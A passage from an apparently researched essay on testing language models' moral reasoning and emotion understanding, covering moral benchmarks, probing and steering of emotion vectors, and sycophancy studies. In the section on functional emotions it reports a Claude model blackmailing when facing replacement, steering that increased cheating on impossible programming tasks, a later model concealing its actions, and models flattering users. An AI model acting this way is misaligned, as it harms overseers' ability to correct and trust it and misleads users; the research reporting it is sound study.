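Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than lay people at judging how much each feature mattered in the new scenarios. No model differed significantly from lay people in explaining why features mattered or in drawing conclusions. The models were therefore weak mostly at noticing what was relevant, which fits the idea that the relevant features had already been picked out in the published scenarios.

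The explanation isn't certain, because the second experiment changed several things at once. Its stories were new as well as less clearly labelled, and different people wrote the human answers. A cleaner test would give a model the same unpublished case twice, once with the relevant features pointed out and once with them mixed in among other details. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer.

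The philosophers' result may mean that training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or that the lay judges couldn't recognise a better analysis. If they couldn't, the favourable ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o are even weaker evidence of good moral reasoning.

### A more optimistic reading

Seth Lazar, who worked on both the experiments and the survey, has since defended the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores reasoning instead of verdicts. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and over 23,000 criteria written by human experts, such as whether an answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Models' open-ended answers generally satisfied about 60–75% of the criteria.

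Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair because the experts had listed considerations while the models had written essays, so they asked models to write lists of criteria too. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84–89% of the experts' points, while the same models' essays covered 68–72%. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

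The second finding is a problem for the benchmark. The first is less impressive than it looks, because the small models did almost as well. Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the experts' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.6%. A measure that can't separate those two probably rewards any long list of standard considerations, such as harm, consent and fairness. Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts'. But naming every possible consideration doesn't show that a model can tell which ones matter in the case at hand.

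### Changes that should make no difference

Oh and Demberg examined the effect of irrelevant changes. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier given such dilemmas to language models and reported their moral preferences. Oh and Demberg found that in Takemoto's dilemmas, choosing the option labeled "Case 1" would have spared pets about three times as often as humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to value pets above people.

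After the options were balanced, four open-weight models answered the same dilemmas in 16 formats. The formats varied the order of the options, their labels ("Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)"), and the punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and Llama 3 8B did so for 1.3%.

In easy cases, where the car could avoid killing anyone, Llama 3.1 70B did much better, averaging 99% correct with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models could follow the instructions but couldn't reason reliably about competing values.

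That conclusion is a little too harsh on Llama 3.1 70B. They also looked at dilemmas whose options differed in only one respect and counted how often the model's answer varied across sets of three formats. It varied 16% of the time for people versus pets, 22% for more versus fewer lives, and 70% for men versus women. Random choices would vary 75% of the time. So the model was close to random about sex, which most people would say shouldn't decide who lives, and much steadier about considerations that most people think are important. Still, a label sometimes changed its choice between people and pets.

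All four models are old by 2026 standards, and they had to answer with one word. But Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues with similar results, in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Hard choices that models always make the same way

In the Harvard working paper *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested whether models notice what kind of moral choice they face. In April 2025, they ran 15 trials each with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B. Every trial included three choices. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A "routine" trade-off sets one ordinary value against another, such as pay against a shorter commute. A "tragic" trade-off sets one sacred value against another, such as workers' safety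 against protecting the environment.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | Chose the first option | Chose neither | Chose the second option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Routine | 4.93 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 87% | 10% | 3% |

The models rated tragic choices as much harder than taboo ones, as people do. But people in earlier studies split about evenly between the two tragic options, while the models nearly always chose workers' safety in one version and flood prevention in the other. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, since the models rated the choices as hard but decided almost uniformly.

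The charge of insincerity goes too far. A person can find a choice agonising and still make it the same way every time. Fifteen runs of one model are also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so less variety is to be expected. The order of the options may also explain the consistency. The safety option came first, and the paper describes no trials with the order reversed. Even in routine trade-offs, the models chose the first option 26 times and the second only three times. Given Oh and Demberg's results, reversing the order is an obvious check.

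### Testing coherence without an answer key

All these tests rely on somebody's view of which considerations are relevant, and many also need a correct verdict. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose a test that needs far less agreement about morality. They argue that a model's decisions must first form a coherent policy, whichever values developers want it to follow. They set four conditions.

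| Condition | What a coherent model does |
|---|---|
| Stability | makes the same decision when only the wording changes |
| Monotonicity | moves in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise |
| Decisiveness | makes the same decision nearly every time in the same situation |
| Pareto viability | chooses an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits |

The researchers wrote three scenarios in which a model acts as an agent and makes one decision. In one, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined an upgrade. The price rises over five levels, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension, and each level is worded in five ways. The model faces every combination 100 times. Further versions make the right choice clear, either because her supervisory contact asks for the upgrade or because the company rules out such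 sales to vulnerable customers.

To measure monotonicity, the researchers divide the net change in a model's decisions by the total movement along the way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recommends the sale 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 30% of the time as the price rises. The net change is 60 points, but the total movement is 30 + 30 + 20 + 20 = 100, so the score is 0.6 before a correction for chance. A model that never turned back would score 1. The four scores then give an overall one:

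C = (stability × monotonicity × decisiveness × Pareto viability)^¼

Multiplying them means that a zero on one condition can't be offset by the others.

None of the nine models met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. The largest effect of wording was in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate of choosing an action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases at one level of one scenario. Success in one scenario didn't predict success in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on a chemical spill and 0.21 on a question about a bank's data policy.

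The same experiment also provides evidence that models respond to what matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Across all models and scenarios, monotonicity was below 0.9 in only 5 of 27 cases. These results also suggest a milder reading of the 99 points. A model may weigh the price under both wordings but change its decision at a slightly lower price under one than under the other. At a price between those two thresholds, the wordings will produce opposite decisions. Such a model is still unreliable near the thresholds.

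Coherence also requires much less than understanding does. Llama 3.3 got a perfect score in the chemical spill scenario, where, according to Libert and colleagues, several smaller models consistently followed the engineer however high the stakes were. Even a thermostat would pass several of these tests. The researchers call their conditions a floor and warn that training models to score well might make them rigid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already showed some rigidity in the data-policy scenario when it insisted on disclosing details from an internal document after the legal team had said the document contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

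### Knowing whose norm applies

The third obstacle Haas and colleagues describe is that morality varies between cultures and areas of life, so whether a verdict is right can depend on the society. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theoretical frameworks behind the tests they surveyed were Western, and Oh and Demberg cite a study that found Delphi's principles close to liberal Western views. Eriksson and colleagues showed that newer models also tended to answer questions about everyday norms as they would for the United States when no society was named.

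When a model calls it rude to leave a restaurant without tipping, it may be treating tipping as an American norm or as a universal one. Varying the restaurant's location independently of other cues would help distinguish these possibilities. The table assumes ordinary restaurants in Chicago, where diners are expected to tip, and in Tokyo, where they aren't.

| Location | Diner's name | Is it rude not to tip? | Answer of a program that goes by the name |
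|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Kate | yes | yes |
| Chicago | Haruka | yes | no |
| Tokyo | Kate | no | yes |
| Tokyo | Haruka | no | no |

This program would get full marks on a test that included only Kate in Chicago and Haruka in Tokyo. A program that always applied the American norm would fail both Tokyo cases. If the question doesn't name a place, a competent model should ask where the restaurant is or state its assumption. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether models recognise when they need more information.

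A model could still pass by recalling that people don't usually tip in Tokyo. To check for this, testers could add a fact that changes what the local norm requires. Suppose the Tokyo café caters to American tourists and states on its menu that the staff live on tips. Somebody who understands why people tip would see that leaving nothing now deprives the staff of their pay, despite the local custom.

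Tipping is an easy example because hardly anyone thinks one country has the correct rule. If Ana had won the prize, she would have had to choose between a year abroad and staying near her ill father. Some communities would expect her to stay, while others would leave the decision to her. Where she lives doesn't settle what she ought to do, since she may disagree with her neighbours. A good adviser could describe both expectations accurately, say which one its advice relies on, and ask what Ana and her father think. It should also keep some moral verdicts fixed, whatever the local custom. If a model approved of cruelty whenever it was told that cruelty was customary somewhere, it would be confusing a report of a norm with a reason to follow it.

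Developers help determine which norm a model applies by default. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for the way institutions turn disagreements into short principles, labels and scores, which developers then use to train and evaluate models. Terms such as "helpful" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups. A model can therefore apply its developer's interpretation consistently without showing users that others exist. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may be necessary to develop tests for particular cultures.

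### Whether people would pass

A defender of language models could object that hardly anyone would pass these tests. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the description gave the number of people saved, 72% preferred the programme with a guaranteed outcome, but only 22% did when it gave the number who would die, although both descriptions gave the same outcomes. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them.

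One view is that critics hold models to a standard of consistency that no adviser meets. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that the best current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Kilov and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for this claim, though it used published scenarios rather than new ones.

As with theory of mind, a few inconsistent answers can't prove that a model lacks understanding, but some kinds of inconsistency are stronger evidence than others. "Saving people" and "letting people die" are morally loaded descriptions, and many people think the difference between them matters in other cases. A verdict that depends on whether an option is called "Case 2" or "(B)" is harder to excuse. Oh and Demberg cite research in which language models' survey answers changed after typos and similar alterations that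 people generally ignore. But neither they nor Libert and colleagues gave their own reworded cases to people, so nobody knows how much people's answers would change on the same material.

People also correct themselves and one another. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem side by side can notice the conflict and reconsider, and a friend who hears a bad argument can object. When a user consults a model once, in private, nothing corrects its answer unless they happen to ask again in different words.

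How consistent a model's moral judgements should be depends on what the model is for. Advice about a surprise party needs no better judgement than an ordinary friend has. But Haas and colleagues also have in mind decisions that hospitals don't leave to the average person, such as who receives an organ transplant.

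## What the internal workings of models show

Two chatbots might both advise a hospital to give a kidney to the same patient, one because she is the sickest and the other because she came first in the question. Testers could find the difference by asking more questions, but only if they think of the right ones. Looking inside the chatbots could reveal it even when their answers are identical, just as it would show that Block's machine looks up its replies. Language models are easier to examine than brains in one respect. As Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* explains, researchers can see every part of a model, though it is unclear how the parts work together.

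### Probes and steering

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, its internal state at that token is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a method for detecting a concept in these numbers. One way to build a probe is to average the activations for texts that involve the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. The result is a list of numbers called a vector. To measure how active the vector is on a new text, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the products.

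Here is an invented example with three activations instead of thousands. Suppose they average (3, 1, 2) on happy stories and (1, 1, 4) on sad ones. The vector for happiness is then (2, 0, −2). A new text with activations (4, 5, 1) scores

(4 × 2) + (5 × 0) + (1 × −2) = 6

and one with activations (1, 5, 4) scores −6, so the first resembles the happy stories and the second the sad ones. Researchers can also train a probe on labelled examples instead of subtracting averages. For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), they trained probes to tell sentences about moral matters, such as fairness or loyalty, from matched neutral sentences.

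An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might show that a model represents that Ana's father is ill, even if the model ignores this when predicting how she will feel about losing the prize. GPT-4o did something similar when it recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould but judged her as if she did.

Steering tests whether a model uses the information. Researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model is working:

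new activations = old activations + (strength × vector)

If adding a "relief" vector makes the model predict that Ana will smile, the vector can influence that prediction. But steering has limits too, because a strong push may produce effects that never occur in normal use. The best evidence therefore combines probing and steering. The probe should respond to the relevant facts, and steering should change the judgement that depends on them.

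### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The most detailed study of emotions inside a model comes from Anthropic, which published it in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built their vectors in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had Claude write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what people did, thought and said.
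3. They ran the stories back through Claude and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions.
5. They removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these patterns presumably had nothing to do with emotion.

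The vectors roughly matched the emotions they were named after. The "sad" vector made words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely, and each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. But because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors capture emotions as Claude portrays them in fiction, which may be more stereotyped than emotions in real life.

### Changing only the dose

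The researchers then tested whether the vectors responded to more than emotional words. They gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number. They measured the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply begins. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

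In another version, the user says they feel really great and the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 mg than when they had taken 1,000 mg. The difference became clear only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with the surrounding words.

This is a small altered-scenario test inside the model, and the result favours the first view, that models infer. A system that echoed the user would register happiness at both doses, and one that relied on emotional words would treat both messages alike. But supporters of the second view can reply that texts about overdoses are usually alarming, so Claude may have learned to associate large doses of Tylenol with alarm, which would still be pattern reproduction, though of a more specific kind.

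The user isn't afraid, and Sofroniew and colleagues say that the fear vector's activity reflects the model's assessment of the situation. The result therefore shows that Claude registers danger, but not that it infers what the user feels. To test whether it does, researchers could keep the dose at 8,000 mg and vary whether the user knows that this is dangerous. A vector for the user's own fear should respond only when the user knows.

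Other tests showed the vectors responding to context in ways that a simple count of happy and sad words couldn't explain. In one, a user describes a marriage as going really well or really badly, then announces an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the later layers still differed between the two cases while Claude processed the words about the party. In another, a user says they are *not* feeling an emotion. The early layers responded to the emotion word, but by the later layers the activity had dropped to nearly zero.

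### The user's emotion and the reply's emotion

To test whether Claude was preparing to echo the user's emotion, the researchers wrote eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the message itself. In one, the user plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. In another, the user calls Claude's last answer useless. The researchers compared the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the colon before the reply. The two were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.11.

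They then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The activity of emotion vectors in the reply correlated more strongly with their activity at the colon just before it (0.87) than at the end of the user's message (0.59). So Claude seems to prepare an emotional tone for its reply that isn't just a copy of the user's.

This is good evidence that Claude doesn't echo automatically, but the researchers chose these eight messages because the tones should differ. The low correlation therefore doesn't show how often Claude echoes people in ordinary conversations. The "loving" vector also became more active at the colon in all eight cases, including one where the user just mentions that honey never spoils. That looks more like a habit of warmth than a response to each person's circumstances, which fits the second view better than the first.

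The researchers also made dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, they built one vector for when the current speaker has it and another for when the other party does. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, so adding one hardly changes the measurement along the other. Claude can therefore represent a user as sad without representing its own character as sad.

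The vectors for the present speaker were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and also when the researchers called the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude seems to use the same representations for its own character as for any other speaker. This resembles the reuse that simulation theory describes, which gives some support to the fourth view. But the separate vectors for the other person don't fit the simplest version of that idea, in which people recognize someone's sadness by becoming sad themselves.

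### Steering preferences

If the emotion vectors only recorded a text's emotional tone, changing them wouldn't necessarily affect Claude's choices. To test this, the researchers had Claude choose between activities two at a time from a list of 64, then ranked them by Elo score. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank low (−0.74).

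The researchers then steered with a vector while Claude read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that gained 212 points would win about 77% of its comparisons with a former equal, and one that lost 303 would win about 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85) with that vector's original correlation with preference.

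The vectors can therefore influence choices, which an accurate probe alone couldn't have shown. But the steering was strong, at 0.5 times the typical overall size of the activations, compared with 0.1 or less in the team's tests of misconduct. And because the researchers steered on the words that described each activity, they may have made the activity seem more pleasant rather than making Claude value the same activity more.

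### Steering towards agreement

The researchers also steered Claude in conversations that tested for sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The paper plots the size of these effects but doesn't give numbers. The sample replies it includes differ a great deal.

In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and selective memory, and proposed painting something specific, dating it and sealing it with a witness. With the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, Claude called the paintings a gift and advised the user to paint joy and healing. At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual.

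At least in Claude, warmth and agreement seem to share some internal mechanisms, and a model could endorse a false belief partly because it is producing a loving tone. The experiment doesn't show whether the steered model still represented the belief as false. If it did, the model would have been sycophantic because it failed to use what it had worked out about the user; otherwise, the "loving" vector would have changed its assessment as well as its tone.

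Later training also affected how Claude responds to flattery. The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the vectors for "happy" and "jubilant" were less active in the finished model, and those for "uneasy" and "troubled" were more active. This suggests that Anthropic's training reduced echoing.

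### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude exhibits *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. Their evidence includes a test in which an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it will be replaced and that the person in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time in one scenario. Steering the model towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%.

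The researchers don't claim that Claude feels desperate, and they say that functional emotions may work very differently from human ones. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor. An actor's beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance, and Claude's representations of its own character's reactions similarly affect its replies.

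Claude's emotion vectors mostly represented whichever emotion was relevant to the current or upcoming words. The researchers found no lasting state like that of a person who stays sad after terrible news even while reading a cheerful sentence. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions, and may later return to representing those relevant to Claude's own part in the conversation. Claude may still seem consistently sad or cheerful because it can use earlier text to activate the same emotion vectors again.

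The team tried to build a probe for a speaker's lasting emotion, and the results show that an accurate probe can be misleading. When characters hid their feelings, the probe identified the right emotion out of 15 about 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of their training examples.

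These results don't refute the third view, that understanding requires feeling. Misselhorn's definition of empathy requires a matching feeling, and a vector that makes blackmail more likely isn't evidence of one. The results do challenge the narrower claim that nothing without feelings could fill the role that emotions have in human choices. Nobody has shown that Claude feels anything, yet its "blissful" and "hostile" vectors affect how it ranks options, a task that Damasio's patient Elliot found hard.

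### What outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it didn't release its code or its stories. Other researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have had to look for similar vectors in models that anyone can download. Two teams have compared the relationships among their vectors with those Anthropic found.

Sofroniew and colleagues had found that their vectors differed mainly along two dimensions, which roughly matched people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same structure in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's method more closely. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories and used them to build vectors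 for the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text.

| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, word embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Apertus-8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, best layer | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The result for pleasantness held up well, but the result for intensity was less reliable. For intensity, Van der Ben and colleagues got correlations above 0.4 using stories written by Gemma but no higher than 0.21 using stories written by Apertus. Hollowell got 0.67 using all 171 emotions, but the typical correlation fell to 0.43 when he used random sets of 27, so he doesn't count the intensity result as replicated.

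The third row matters most to the dispute between the first two views. A word embedding is the fixed list of numbers a model assigns to a token before it takes any context into account. Hollowell built emotion vectors from these embeddings alone and found much of the structure already there. For example, "afraid" and "scared" had almost the same direction. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected that simple embeddings might show something similar and called their own finding unsurprising. A sensible arrangement of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model infers emotions, because it can come from which words people use together. Intensity is a partial exception, since it emerged clearly only in Gemma's later layers.

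Even if a model represented pleasantness and intensity perfectly, they would also be a poor guide to somebody's feelings. Anger and fear, for instance, are both unpleasant and intense. Claude's vectors for the two fell into separate groups, but that doesn't show that Claude told them apart by appraising the cause of a situation and the person's control over it.

Hollowell also checked which passages in ordinary documents activated his vectors most. The top-20 lists for 16 kinds of fear had 320 places in total, but only 72 different passages filled them. Hollowell describes the fear vectors as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" on these passages. So having separate vectors for "frightened" and "unnerved" does not by itself show that the model makes fine distinctions between them in practice.

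Neither team steered its models, so their findings don't show whether the vectors influence behaviour. Other groups have changed the emotional tone of other models' output by intervening on the models' activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. But changing a model's tone is a much weaker result than changing how often it cheats or blackmails someone.

### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that Anthropic's emotion vectors may represent features of a situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a probe built from emotional stories would pick up those features. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work by making the model treat its situation as having few options left.

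Peiris points out that steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more on impossible programming tasks without making its text sound desperate. She also discusses an episode from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector was active while the model struggled, and the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose when it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks the rise is odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing.

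The first point is stronger than the second. A desperate person can look calm, but without any visible sign, Peiris's explanation remains possible. The wrong proof is less puzzling, because a student who thinks a bad proof is good will be satisfied with it, just as Ana was overjoyed by the website's mistake.

Peiris proposes testing the two explanations on some episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had examined these episodes with a different method, which splits activations into more specific features, and found that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. If the emotion vectors did not change in those episodes, they would be missing something that matters for the model's behaviour. If they changed along with the concealment features, the emotional interpretation would be more plausible.

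If Peiris is right, Anthropic's talk of functional emotions is misleading, but that wouldn't necessarily weaken the view that models infer emotions. "Few options left" is close to the appraisal that a person has little control, so a model that represented such facts would have some of what it needs to infer emotions. Peiris's own account is closer to the view that models mirror emotions, since she describes the model as completing the pattern that suits its situation. Her evidence doesn't show which view is right.

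### Keeping track of who believes what

Research on beliefs shows more about how a model reaches an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In a story like those they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

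Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores labels linking this drink to the second character and the second container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back to the place with matching labels, which identifies the answer as the second drink. It then looks back again to retrieve the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback.

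The researchers tested this by copying activations from a second story. Suppose the answer to that story is its first drink, tea. They took the activations at the last token of its prompt and put them in the same place while the model was answering the question about Carla. Doing this in the later layers made the 70-billion-parameter model answer "tea", so those activations already contained the word. The model answered "beer" when they did it in the middle layers.

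Beer is the first drink in the story about Bob and Carla, but it isn't the right answer to either story. The copied activations must therefore have represented something like "the first drink". A system that associated Carla with coffee, or had copied the word "tea", wouldn't answer "beer". This is some of the best evidence for the first view, because it shows a procedure that works with any drink.

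However, the procedure may rely more on memory than on tracking beliefs. When neither character sees the other, each knows only about their own container, so the model can answer by retrieving who filled which container. The answer depends more on beliefs in stories where Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues found that the model then creates another label, which it uses to add what Carla did to what Bob knows.

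Even then, the story states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work that out. The transparent bag of popcorn required this step, and GPT-4 did much better once Pi and colleagues spelled out what the character had recognised. A model could have a reliable way to use facts about who knows what and still fail because it never worked them out. The team also analysed only 80 simple stories that the models had answered correctly, so the experiment explains these successes but doesn't measure how often models succeed.

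### Appraisals and moral concepts

For emotions, the equivalent would be to find a model's representation of an appraisal and show that it affects the emotion the model predicts. Tak and colleagues (2025) studied how open-weight models infer what characters feel and, according to Hollowell, found that this inference happens mainly in the middle layers. This suggests that the models process the story before predicting an emotion, but it doesn't show that they use appraisals to do so. Steering can help test that. Suppose a model is given a story in which a student fails an exam, and researchers strengthen its representation that the student is to blame. If the model uses appraisals as people are thought to, its prediction should shift from anger towards guilt. Strengthening a general representation of bad events shouldn't have the same effect.

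In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts inside 14 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they built a vector by comparing short scenarios about it with scenarios about the other concerns or about breaches of convention. The comparison with breaches of convention, which draws on Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional violations, should keep the vectors from merely detecting that somebody broke a rule.

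They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The models were not shown the labels, but the vectors separated the posts in ways that matched them. Models that had only learned to predict text already had this structure, and later training altered parts of it. Steering the models with the vectors also shifted their moral answers in predictable directions. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language".

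This counts against the most dismissive version of the second view, which holds that nothing inside a model corresponds to moral concepts. But finding five directions isn't surprising, because the researchers started with scenarios written to fit the five categories. It is also much easier to recognise that a post is about fairness than to judge whether somebody acted unfairly. A program that had learned only which words go with cheating could recognise the topic without being able to judge the act.

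The steering results have a similar gap, because they show that a representation of fairness can influence a verdict but not that the model activates it for the right reasons. To test that, researchers could measure a representation's activation on pairs of cases that share most of their wording but differ in a morally relevant fact. In the library, for example, a representation of harm should be more active when someone sees a real fire and keeps quiet than when a boy reading a storybook stops before the word "Fire!". If steering with that representation also changed the model's verdict on the person who saw the fire, it would be evidence that the model judges the person's silence by the danger and not by the rule on the sign.

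## Whether a model responds to a person's situation or echoes the person

In most of the tests described so far, a model judged characters in a story. People who ask a chatbot for advice are usually involved in the situation they describe, and they often show how they feel and which answer they want, so a model can please them by echoing those feelings and giving that answer.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how easily echoing someone's feelings can be mistaken for empathy. Someone asked how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was completely understandable to feel anxious and that the user was not alone. A human adviser suggested thinking of all the times the user couldn't reply straight away, and assuming that friends were in the same position. GPT-4o's reply would suit almost any cause of anxiety, while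 the adviser's only makes sense for an unanswered message because it uses a likely reason for the silence.

The user may still feel better understood by GPT-4o. In interviews for *Measuring Perceived Empathy in Generative AI* (2025), people thought ChatGPT was showing cognitive empathy when it mirrored their feelings and used validating language. But a model needs no insight to recognize a feeling that someone has just stated.

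### A dispute told by both sides

Researchers can test whether a model echoes people by having both parties to a dispute ask it about the same facts. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $900 deposit to repaint walls that faded over ten years. Both accept that a deposit covers damage but not ordinary wear, so the landlord is in the wrong. The tenant asks the model whether she was wrong to demand the money back, and in a separate conversation the landlord asks whether he was wrong to keep it.

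A model that applies the norm blames the landlord both times, while one that echoes the writer blames the other party. A program that always sides with tenants would also blame the landlord both times, so the test needs a second version of the facts, in which the tenant has knocked a hole in the wall and the repair costs $900. The table shows whom four simple systems would blame.

| System | Faded walls, tenant writes | Faded walls, landlord writes | Hole, tenant writes | Hole, landlord writes |
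|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the norm | landlord | landlord | tenant | tenant |
| Echoes the user | landlord | tenant | landlord | tenant |
| Sides with tenants | landlord | landlord | landlord | landlord |
| Blames the user | tenant | landlord | tenant | landlord |

The echoing system is right in two of the four cases, and it would get a perfect score on a test in which every user was in the right.

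The two accounts must contain the same facts. Real landlords tend to leave out the age of the paint, and a model that changed its verdict because of that omission would be reasoning correctly from what it had read.

### What four chatbots did with 1,000 disputes

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested models in spring 2026 on 1,000 disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the poster in every case. A second version of each dispute told the story from the other party's point of view. The models had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault" without explanation.

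The researchers put the disputes to each model through both the programming interface (API) that developers use and the website that the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

| Model | Through the API | On the public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

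A coin toss for each verdict would clear both parties 25% of the time. Random answers can't explain the website results for ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers asked three times on the websites, and 91.4% of the results were the same each time. Gemini's low figures are harder to interpret, because a model that blamed every user would score 0%.

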